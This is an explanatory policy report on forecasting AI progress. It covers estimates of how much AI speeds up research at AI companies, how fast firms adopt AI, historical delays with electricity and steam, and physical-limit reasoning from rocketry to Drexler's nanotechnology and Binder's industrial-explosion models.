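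Software progress depends on both labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up software progress by a given factor requires speeding up labor by the square of that factor. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the software speed-up, which gives a labor speed-up of 4 to 9. Ideas have also become harder to find after months of fast progress, so she thinks the labor speed-up may now be about 10. That would be as if every researcher had ten working days for each day that passed. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

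Kwa (2026) used a different method and reached a lower figure for spring 2026. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, then under the simplest economic model their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The estimate barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work, the usual point of dispute, and stays between 2.75 and 2.91 either way. If code substitutes poorly, researchers would cut back on coding and gain a lot of time for other things, so AI must have made them about 23 times faster per hour of coding to produce that much code. If it substitutes well, they would spend most of their time coding, and an hourly speed-up of about five times would be enough.

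Strict bottlenecks don't fit the figures, however. In the two-week project above, researchers could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase means either that they can partly get around the bottleneck or that they are writing a lot of code they don't need.

Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. Developers in an earlier METR trial wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value of 1.83, and assuming AI helps most with unimportant code, lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also write things they would not have bothered with before, such as a web page to display one experiment. Kwa still puts the speed-up at about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

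The share of time spent coding affects the estimate more than any of the refinements do. Kwa fixes it at 50% and says that a fuller analysis should vary it. The basic estimate would be 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers spent their time before and after they had AI.

Kwa's and Cotra's estimates contradict each other less than they seem to. Greenblatt's formula converts a 2.8-fold labor speed-up into research that is about 1.8 times faster. The first step of Cotra's argument implies that this would raise the overall pace of progress by only 40 to 50%. But Kwa's estimate dates from several months earlier and covers only help with coding, and Cotra worked backward from a doubling that may not be exact.

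The same figures offer a rough check on Kwa's February model. The middle of its ranges implies a labor speed-up of about 2.5 by January 2027, and the fastest combination implies about 6.5, if software keeps improving fivefold a year. If Cotra's figure of 10 is right, the speed-up is already greater than in any run of the model, but Kwa's own later estimate is consistent with the model.

More direct evidence would help, but the usual methods have problems. Engineers and researchers surveyed by METR (2026) gave median estimates that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. But people are bad at judging this. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also considered a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing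 of its questions.

Randomized trials avoid that problem, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains why they have become unreliable too. Some developers refuse to take part, or withhold the tasks where they expect AI to help most, because they don't want to work without it. Others run several AI agents at once, so nobody can say how long any single task took. Both problems get worse as AI improves.

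Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests testing for a fourfold speed-up by considering whether the company would be equally happy with no AI but staff who did everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. The post considers a fourfold speed-up in this sense very unlikely. It was about an earlier model, but the definition is still useful because many of the larger numbers in circulation are quoted without specifying exactly what has sped up.

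### Whether AI can choose the experiments

If AI only writes code, a shortage of chips for experiments will eventually limit the loop. The loop could go further if AI also chose better experiments, because each chip would then produce more knowledge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments for every model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem, 24 in all, and the best of their attempts on each problem set the standard.

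Claude Opus 5.5 did best, matching the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental compute, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

By contrast, the final scores from the same experiments double every 14.6 months, with no break in the trend. The acceleration therefore fails one test for a robust feature, which is that it holds under other ways of measuring. It could still be real, because a model might reach a good answer much sooner without ending up with a much better one, and if chips are the bottleneck, the time saved is what matters. But a planner who extrapolates the three-month doubling is relying on one choice of units and less than a year of data.

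*TasteVal* also gives the model its research problem, and choosing the problem is a large part of research taste. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to write research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of them with what researchers published in 2026. The models were about as good as people at anticipating broad directions, but much worse at specific approaches. This test rewards agreement with human researchers, so it would penalize a brilliant idea that nobody else had. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

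AI is at or above expert level at running a well-defined line of research but clearly weaker at deciding which line to pursue. For now, people can compensate by choosing the problems themselves. But if everything else gets ten times faster, the time people take to choose will limit the pace of research.

### Telling the regimes apart

METR's finding doesn't show whether progress at Anthropic will now accelerate, hold steady or fade. Suppose AI doubled research effort once, and effort then went back to growing as before. Software progress would immediately double, but the faster progress would also make new ideas harder to find sooner, so the pace would gradually slow. With β between 0.3 and 1, and efficiency growing fivefold a year beforehand, the pace a year later would be only 1.1 to 1.4 times the old rate.

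To keep the doubled pace for a year, research effort would have to grow by an extra factor of 5^β on top of its old growth. The growth equation therefore gives different predictions for the year after a doubling in software progress:

| Regime | Pace a year later, compared with the old rate | Extra growth in research effort during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1.1 to 1.4 times | None |
| Steady | 2 times | 1.6 to 5 times |
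| Accelerating | More than 2 times | More than that |

These predictions are for software alone, so checking them against benchmark scores requires subtracting the effect of extra training compute. The scores are also too imprecise to distinguish the three rows, since METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 covers them all. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which favors the lower two rows, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That is a good reason to prepare for the last row, but a single doubling isn't enough evidence to expect it.

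Measuring the bottlenecks could give an earlier answer than benchmark scores. If AI starts choosing research problems as well as experienced people do, one of the main limits on the loop is going away. If researchers are waiting longer for chips while more of their code waits to be run, the limit on experiments is starting to slow them down. Developers already have most of this information. The figures would be more informative if several companies reported them in the same way, because one company's speed-up may come from catching up with rivals or from a single good idea.

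A government can test each plan against all three regimes by making them columns in a table like the one for the ten-year AI budget. It can't wait to find out which regime is right before starting work that takes years. In the first table in this section, software after two years is 49 times as efficient in the accelerating case and 16 times as efficient in the fading case. An agency that takes two years to recruit and train its specialists would have to start before the gap grew that large.

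## How fast AI spreads through firms and the economy

Faster research inside an AI company changes the rest of the economy only when other people use the results. A bank with access to a better model still has to find a use for it, satisfy its auditors and retrain its staff. If those steps take a fairly steady amount of time, planners could estimate when AI will affect jobs, tax revenue or hospitals without forecasting how the models will improve.

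### Four stages and their delays

The best-known argument that this will be slow comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades to transform the economy, even if models keep improving quickly. They divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages:

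1. Researchers develop a method with new abilities, such as the large language model.
2. Companies build products on it, such as a code editor that writes part of the program.
3. People start using the products and learn what they are good for.
4. Organizations, professions and laws change to make full use of them.

Each stage has its own maximum speed. Suppose four stages happen one after another, with AI research taking one year and the others taking two, three and ten. If AI research became instantaneous, the total would fall only from 16 years to 15.

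In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people who have a tool may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT added reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The fourth stage is the least predictable because many people have to agree to change. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

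Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their core claim almost tautological. The order of the stages is hard to dispute, since a hospital can't reorganize around a product that doesn't exist yet. The claim that the process takes decades is separate, and it rests largely on the history of earlier technologies.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. They also want to shorten the delays this causes. For example, even if AI finds promising drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years, so they ask whether computer simulations could do some of the testing. A planner who relies on the length of clinical trials is assuming that such reforms will fail or take a long time.

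### What happened with electricity

Thomas Edison opened New York's first central power station in 1882. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) showed that electric motors still made up less than 5% of the mechanical drive capacity of American factories in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) then grew about five percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the previous decade. The spread of electric motors statistically accounts for about half that acceleration.

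Factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts, and gained almost nothing. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, according to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work. Without the shafts, factories could be light, single-story buildings with the machines in the order that suited the work. But owners had little reason to abandon a building that still worked, so the first industries to make the change were those that were expanding and building new plants.

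Steam took even longer than electricity to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt's patent. The industries that used it were at first too small to affect the national total. For computers, the delay was about 25 years, from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the rise in American productivity growth in the mid-1990s. Three cases with debatable starting dates can't establish that the delays are getting shorter, but they are a reason not to assume that every technology will take forty years, as electricity did.

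History also doesn't settle what happens to growth once a technology has spread. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, point out that an invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth only until everyone has it, while other inventions raise it for much longer. A finance ministry can't tell from adoption figures which kind AI is.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

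Recent surveys put the share of firms using AI between a quarter and more than two thirds. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question from producing goods or services to any business function, and the figure jumped. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share answering yes to the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If that pace continued, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029.

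More than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, according to purchase data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, cited in FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. These measures cover different firms and define use differently, so a planner can't treat any of the levels as the adoption rate, but both American series are rising.

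Even the official data series on AI adoption keeps changing. The U.S. Census Bureau reworded its question again in October 2026 because of a presidential order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). A government that wants to use AI adoption as a signpost should probably pay for a survey question whose wording can't be changed.

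The Census survey counts a firm as a user if even one employee used AI once, but David's figure for motors measured their share of factory power. The nearest equivalent for AI is its share of working time. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week, and the figure for generative AI in Narayanan's conference slides is 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. By that measure, AI is about where electric motors were in 1899. But hours understate AI's role, because an AI agent can work all night without using any of an employee's time.

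Most firms have noticed little effect from AI so far. Nine in ten of the executives reported no change in employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year, which would be hard to detect in national statistics.

### Where the extra code goes

Programmers have used AI more heavily than almost anyone, so delays in software are especially informative. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Many people who appear not to use AI do so privately, so the researchers compared each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. These are the combined effects of three generations of tools:

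| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap between commits and releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the newest tools, agents that work unattended, add to the figure for commits but not to the one for releases, because they can't release software themselves. Without these agents, commits rise by 140% instead of 180%, which is still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

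Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by people's limited capacity to review and finish the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both start at 1 and have equal weight, output at a single stage is:

*Y* = (½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

*X* is the amount of code AI supplies, and *H* is human effort. Doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. If AI also lets reviewers review twice as much code, the maximum output doubles.

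AI coding tools have changed, but they still increase the amount of code written far more than the number of releases. Early tools that completed a line of code raised the number of lines by 228% and releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines by 741% and releases by 20%, and most of the extra code still didn't reach a release.

Users didn't clearly benefit from the additional software either. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. The data don't cover software that companies build for themselves, which can be valuable without being downloaded from a marketplace.

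### Ten months to double one company's output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows the reorganization stage inside one software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, but the company approached its target only in the tenth month.

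Little changed when the order went out. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and grew further as they kept using it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, allowing for changes that affected everyone, and attribute to AI an increase to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The true effect could be as large as the full doubling, because some of AI's benefits may have reached all the developers at once. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

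This was close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and enthusiastic management. A planner could reasonably treat ten months as the fast end of the range for a large organization that has to change how its staff work.

But the company eased the bottleneck in human review within months by accepting less human checking. Each reviewer faced twice as many pull requests, so the company shifted much of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment in review fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to reverse more of its changes than before, although that is a crude measure and would miss slow damage to the code.

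### Going around slow organizations

Eric Drexler expects this to happen on a much larger scale. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that AI will get around obstacles by replacing whole processes and "bypassing inflexible organizations entirely". For example, an insurer that takes ten years to reorganize may lose its customers before then if a new company with a hundred employees can handle claims better.

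AI might also speed up its own adoption, unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory or teach workers to use it. In *The Platform*, Drexler argues that AI can accelerate the design, development, production, deployment and adaptation of new systems, and that people need less training to use a system they can talk to. He says "can" here means "can eventually", so his argument includes no dates.

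Old software is one obstacle that AI may eventually remove, since models have already had some success at rebuilding real programs from scratch in Epoch AI's tests. If companies could replace their old programs this way, the small gains that He and colleagues found in older projects might grow. But rebuilding a program has an unusually clear goal, which is to reproduce what the old one did. Moving a hospital to a new records system also means changing how its staff work.

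Some evidence on firms fits the bypass argument. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms, much as expanding industries were the first to adopt electric motors. But electrification still took decades, even with newcomers taking part. In the Census data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees also use AI, compared with 21 to 24% of those with fewer than 50. This gap is weaker evidence against the bypass argument than it looks, since a large firm is more likely to have at least one user.

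Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining bottlenecks often lie outside the technology. Earlier computing has already sped up much of the work that AI does well, while regulation and other such constraints hold back the rest. In a legal dispute, both sides can use AI to produce more documents without settling it any sooner. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

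Both sides could be right about different industries. A new software company can reach customers almost immediately, but a new hospital needs a building, licensed doctors and patients who trust it. Some organizations, such as tax offices, can't have competitors at all. The bypass argument is strongest where customers can switch easily and mistakes are easy to reverse.

### Which delays a planner can use

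| Delay | Evidence on its length | Where it matters most | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access to a new model | Almost none | Hardly anywhere | Already gone for most users |
| Learning to use it well | Ten months to double output at one eager company | Software and office work | Easier products, agents that work unattended |
| Reorganizing work and checks | Decades for factories, months for one company's code review | Large firms, public agencies, old computer systems | New competitors, willingness to accept fewer human checks |
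| Trials, approval and licensing | Years for new drugs | Medicine and other heavily regulated work | Changes in the law or in how regulators test |
| Replacing buildings and equipment | About two decades for factory motors to go from under 5% to half | Manufacturing, transport, power | New plants, cheaper equipment |

Delays in approval and construction look stable enough to support commitments of about five years. A health ministry can assume that most drugs AI discovers in 2027 won't reach ordinary patients before the 2030s, though it should watch for new drug-testing rules, which usually come with public notice. In software, a plan that depends on slow adoption could be out of date within a year. Office work in banks, law firms and government falls between these cases, and the order of the stages there is more predictable than their dates.

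AI use can spread quickly in regulated industries, depending on what it is used for. In the Census data, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, more than the average for all businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor cite surveys in which a majority of doctors used AI, partly for jobs like transcribing notes, while the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Operators of power, water and similar systems may not be cautious about adopting AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can put safeguards in place.

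### Harms that need only a few users

Slow average adoption of AI offers little protection against someone who wants to break into a bank's computers. An attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce, so they can use a capable model almost as soon as they get it. If 300 million people have access to a model and one in a million wants to misuse it this way, there are 300 potential attackers.

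Slow adoption can increase the danger, because defenders are often slow to change. A criminal group might adopt a new model in a week, while a hospital needs months to test and install a security update. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some harms people expected soon, such as AI manipulating elections, had not happened by 2025, so access alone doesn't guarantee misuse. Still, a government that expects AI to take twenty years to transform the economy should base its deadline for protecting hospitals and power grids on when attackers can get a capable model. A model that anyone can download will probably be available within a year of the first closed model with the same ability.

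## What physical limits and technical dependencies let planners infer

Physical laws are fixed, unlike many of the delays in adopting AI, which a government can shorten by changing a rule. These laws limit what any machine can do, and they also let engineers work out a lower bound on what future machines could do, sometimes decades before anyone can build them. Planners may also be able to infer the order in which new abilities will arrive from technical dependencies, where one development needs another first.

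### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler's name for working out such minimums is exploratory engineering. In ordinary engineering a design leads to a product. Here, as LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains, it leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a capability and define it precisely, such as reaching the speed needed to stay in orbit.
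2. Design a crude version from well-understood physics, assuming the less favorable value wherever there is doubt.
3. If the crude version still works on paper, conclude that at least this much is possible.

The conclusion contains no date and leaves open whether anyone will want to build the technology. The rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth described the second step in *Rockets in Planetary Space* (1923). He used the least favorable exhaust speed in his calculations, because a rocket that reached the required height on that assumption would surely reach it in practice.

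### Why hydrogen could reach orbit and gunpowder couldn't

The classic example is *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) by Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy, a schoolteacher in a small Russian town. A rocket pushes itself forward by throwing gas backward, and it gets lighter as it burns its propellant. Ignoring gravity and air, its final speed is:

*V* = *u* × ln(*M*full / *M*empty)

Here *u* is the exhaust speed, and the two masses are the rocket's with and without propellant. The mass ratio needed to reach speed *V* is therefore e^(*V*/*u*), which rises steeply as the exhaust gets slower. A low orbit requires a speed of about 7,900 meters per second.

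| Propellant | Exhaust speed (m/s) | Full mass ÷ empty mass |
|---|---|---|
| Powder in an ordinary rocket | 305 | 180 billion |
| Smokeless powder with a tapered nozzle | 2,440 | 26 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, modern engines | 4,400 | 6 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, Tsiolkovskiy's figure | 5,700 | 4 |

The powder speeds come from measurements in Robert Goddard's *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919). An ordinary powder rocket would have to weigh 180 million tonnes at launch to put one kilogram into orbit. By Tsiolkovskiy's figures, a hydrogen rocket needs only three kilograms of propellant for every kilogram of everything else.

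Nobody could build an orbital rocket in 1903. But as Drexler points out in a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, engineers of the early 20th century understood propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminum structures. They could therefore be confident that orbital flight was possible before they had the metalworking skills for it.

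Tsiolkovskiy's assumptions were optimistic. He assumed that all the chemical energy would go into the motion of the exhaust, admitted that his energy figure was somewhat exaggerated, and wrote that liquefying hydrogen posed no special difficulty. His conclusion still held because it had room for error. With the exhaust speed of a modern engine, and 20% more speed to allow for gravity and air resistance, the mass ratio is still only about 9. Planners can test any argument of this kind by checking how wrong its inputs could be before the conclusion fails.

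The calculation is less reliable for ruling things out. Goddard got eight times the exhaust speed of an ordinary powder rocket by using a better powder and nozzle. In the 1960s NASA put small satellites into orbit with Scout, a multistage rocket that burned only solid fuel. Correct figures for an ordinary powder rocket would therefore have misled anyone who used them to rule out reaching orbit with solid fuel.

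Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal for communications satellites also rested on simple physics. A satellite about 35,800 kilometers above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot, and three of them can relay signals almost everywhere except near the poles. Clarke also imagined living quarters for a crew, but physics didn't require them and they turned out to be unnecessary. In Arb Research's count, fewer than half of his long-range predictions came true, so this one may have succeeded more because physics constrained the answer than because Clarke was a good forecaster.

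Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) puts Tsiolkovskiy 41 years ahead of the first rocket to reach space, and Clarke about 19 years ahead of the satellites he described. It also says that these examples were chosen to support its case. Nobody has a full list of similar studies whose proposed machines were never built. Even with such a list, it would be hard to tell which studies were wrong, because a machine that hasn't been built might still be possible, and a mistaken claim that it is possible can go unrefuted for a century.

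### Whether the distant future is easier to predict

Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI, claiming that its eventual abilities are easier to foresee than next year's. To show how unpredictable the near term is, *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* notes that robots and self-driving cars arrived later than people expected, while AI did unexpectedly well at protein folding and writing. Drexler expects that in the long run AI will greatly increase people's capacity to design, build and deploy things.

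Physical limits can be easier to predict than near-term developments. In 1903, Tsiolkovskiy could calculate a rocket's mass ratio more confidently than anyone could have predicted the next year's experiments.

AI has no equivalent of the rocket equation, however. Tsiolkovskiy had a definite speed to reach and a formula that connected it to the propellant, but planners have no such target or formula for "greatly expanded capacity". The best substitute is the argument that human brains already do the work in question, so physics must allow some machine to do it, and people can copy and speed up machines. This is a good argument that machines could eventually at least match human ability, but it doesn't show that present methods lead there. It also fails the lead-time test, because a ministry planning for 2036 can't use it to judge whether machines will have reached that level by then.

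### The record of molecular nanotechnology

Drexler's best-known use of the method has produced no working machine so far. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he analyzed factories in which tiny mechanical devices guide reactive molecules so that every atom of the product ends up where the designer wants it. He gave a typical calculation in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015). With parts spaced a nanometer (a billionth of a meter) apart and moving at 10 centimeters per second, one device could perform 100 million reactions per second. Drexler cut this to one million to be safe and concluded that a factory about a meter across could still make the parts for a copy of itself in about 1,000 seconds.

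That hundredfold margin allows for errors about speed, but it doesn't address how to make the first factory. Drexler said in the same conversation that hard nanomachines are simple to design, though nobody can make them yet.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought the idea was impossible. He argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat to handle atoms, and later that such machines would have to resemble enzymes and could work only in water. Drexler replied that Smalley was attacking proposals he had never made, and that enzymes can also work in other solvents. The two argued in print in December 2003 without settling the matter.

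The US National Academies reached a more neutral verdict in a review requested by Congress. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found the ideas difficult to evaluate because so few experiments had demonstrated the key concepts. It acknowledged that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency that such factories would eventually reach. The review placed this work in the tradition of Tsiolkovskiy's 1903 paper on rocketry, but the same sentence also mentioned studies of space elevators, which nobody has built, making the comparison less flattering. It recommended funding experiments that connect the theory to the laboratory.

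Supporters welcomed the review. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presented it as a call for experiments. Staff from several US national laboratories then took part in the institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007). In a later article for the Oxford Martin School, Drexler described the assessment as favorable and wrote that the greatest remaining challenges were institutional and informational rather than technical. That reading of the assessment is generous. The committee asked for demonstrations because it couldn't judge the technology without them.

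The predicted dates have held up less well than the physics. In 1995 Drexler expected working molecular assemblers within about thirty years. By 2015 he didn't expect the factories within another ten, though he thought a well-organized program might build them in that time. The National Research Council based its date on a trend rather than a design. If the smallest features on mass-produced chips kept halving about every five years, they would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years, though the committee warned that the actual course would depend on things nobody could predict.

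The economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but not his expectation of sudden change. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that the same physical limits are consistent with steady progress for centuries, or with much slower progress for millennia. He guessed that researchers had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, leaving one to three centuries to go. (At a constant pace, his percentages give about 60 to 240 years.) Hanson argues that Drexler's case for speed rests only on how quickly finished nanotechnology could do many things. He compares this to jet aircraft, whose ability to circle the world in a couple of days did not mean that the first industrial country could conquer it that quickly.

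### Adding AI to the calculation

One of Hanson's readers objected that his estimate assumes human minds do the research, and that the remaining progress might take far less time if AI does it. Epoch AI's essay proposes replacing this kind of exchange with calculations. Analysts would first define a technology concretely, then state their assumptions about AI, such as the number of AI workers, how fast they think and what machines they control. They would then estimate how long these workers would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use. By varying the assumptions, analysts could find out whether a hundredfold increase in thinking speed saves decades or only a few years.

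Cotra argues that a population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could quickly become that capable, but says almost nobody has worked out how hard the spacecraft would be to develop.

Epoch AI argues that nobody needs to model a superintelligence, which critics say can't be done. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This gives planners another way to find a lower bound on what superintelligence could do, but not an upper bound, since smarter systems might succeed where weaker ones fail.

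In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast a solar power system could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. This is the only public example of such a calculation that Epoch AI could find. The result depends mainly on the energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days, which limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can keep growing.

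Today's solar panels take about a year to pay back their energy, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder's would last one year. They are thin plastic films with two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimeter thick, which robots roll out over the ground and staple down. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night. With 1,000 kilometers of power lines, the whole system pays back its energy in about ten days. Binder then adds further obstacles:

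| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, lines and batteries | 7 days |
| Time to process the materials | 9 days |
| Energy and time to build the factories | 16 days |
| Up to 12 days of delay at each link in the supply chain | about a month at most |

The estimate is fairly insensitive to details, because the energy goes into many components. But the absorbing layers aren't yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested one battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, though the design requires it to last a year. Known reserves of cesium and iodine would run out after a few doublings of world power use, so builders would eventually need a different design or new sources of these elements.

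Binder's result shows only that energy wouldn't prevent the economy from doubling in a month. The supply of robots or computer chips still might, and Binder says these constraints are much harder to analyze from physical principles.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) models all industries, assuming that robots replace every worker but production methods stay as they were in the US in 2017. Output then doubles about once a year, or in under two years with construction delays included. Starting from today's economy, which has few robots, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The four-year figure is the most relevant to the reactor loans. If AI that could do all human work arrived in 2030, American power generation could double by 2034 in Binder's model, around the time the ten reactors start up.

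### What is possible and what people build

The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Between 1958 and the mid-1960s, American physicists designed Orion, a spacecraft to be propelled by nuclear explosions. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space, and nobody built the spacecraft.

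Binder expects regulation to slow automated industry but not stop it, because any country that allowed it would become vastly richer, and at least one would allow it. This argument about incentives is reasonable, but it is a forecast of political behavior and lacks the certainty of the payback calculation. Orion doesn't refute Binder, because it offered no comparable profit.

Physical limits can also be too loose to help. Lenders would like to know the least power that computing will need in 2036. But Drexler told Open Philanthropy that atomically precise chips could cut the power needed for a given computation by a factor of roughly a million. If physics permits anything close to that, the minimum demand for the reactors' power that lenders can infer from physical limits is close to zero. Actual demand depends on how fast chips improve and how much more computing people buy.

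### Testing Drexler's order of arrival

Drexler's order of arrival from the first section has five steps in full, each with a reason for its place:

| Capability | Drexler's reason for its place | How strict the link is |
|---|---|---|
| Provably secure software | AI is improving fast at coding and theorem proving | A trend, not a requirement |
| Selective, verifiable transparency between rivals | It needs trustworthy software | Strict only for some kinds of checking |
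| Enormous productive capacity | Manufacturing systems are harder to develop than software or sensors | A guess about difficulty |
| Rapid design, deployment and adaptation of new systems at scale | It needs productive capacity | Strict for hardware, not for software |
| Overwhelming deployment of verifiably defensive systems | It needs all of the above | Strict for mass-produced hardware that rivals must be able to check |

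The evidence for the first step has become stronger. In 2025, Drexler cited a system that broke theorems into parts and proved them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In August 2026, Binder wrote that AI had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and AI has since produced computer-checked proofs of famous ones. A shortage of people who can write difficult proofs is therefore much less likely to hold back secure software than it was in 2025.

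But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification. Mathematicians usually agree on what a famous conjecture states before anyone proves it, whereas a hospital would first have to define who may see which records, including in emergencies. If that rule is wrong, software proven to follow it can still expose patients' records. Proofs also rely on assumptions about the hardware. In 2018 researchers revealed that many common processors could leak secrets through small differences in timing, even when the software had no errors. Hospitals would also still have to replace their old programs. AI will probably be able to write provably secure software well before most organizations run it.

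The second link is loose because selective transparency doesn't always require trustworthy software. Selective transparency means letting a rival confirm one fact, such as the number of missiles at a base, without learning anything else. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and human inspectors to check compliance with arms treaties long before anyone could prove large programs secure. Trustworthy software becomes essential when the checking runs on a computer that both sides must trust with secret data. Even then, they would need to secure only the inspection equipment, not every computer in both countries.

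Manufacturing's place is the weakest part of the order, because factories can expand without arms inspections. If AI could run robots well, a country might build up production at the pace Binder describes while its diplomats were still negotiating what inspectors could see. Drexler may be right that manufacturing is technically harder, but transparency also requires rivals to agree, which fast technical progress doesn't guarantee.

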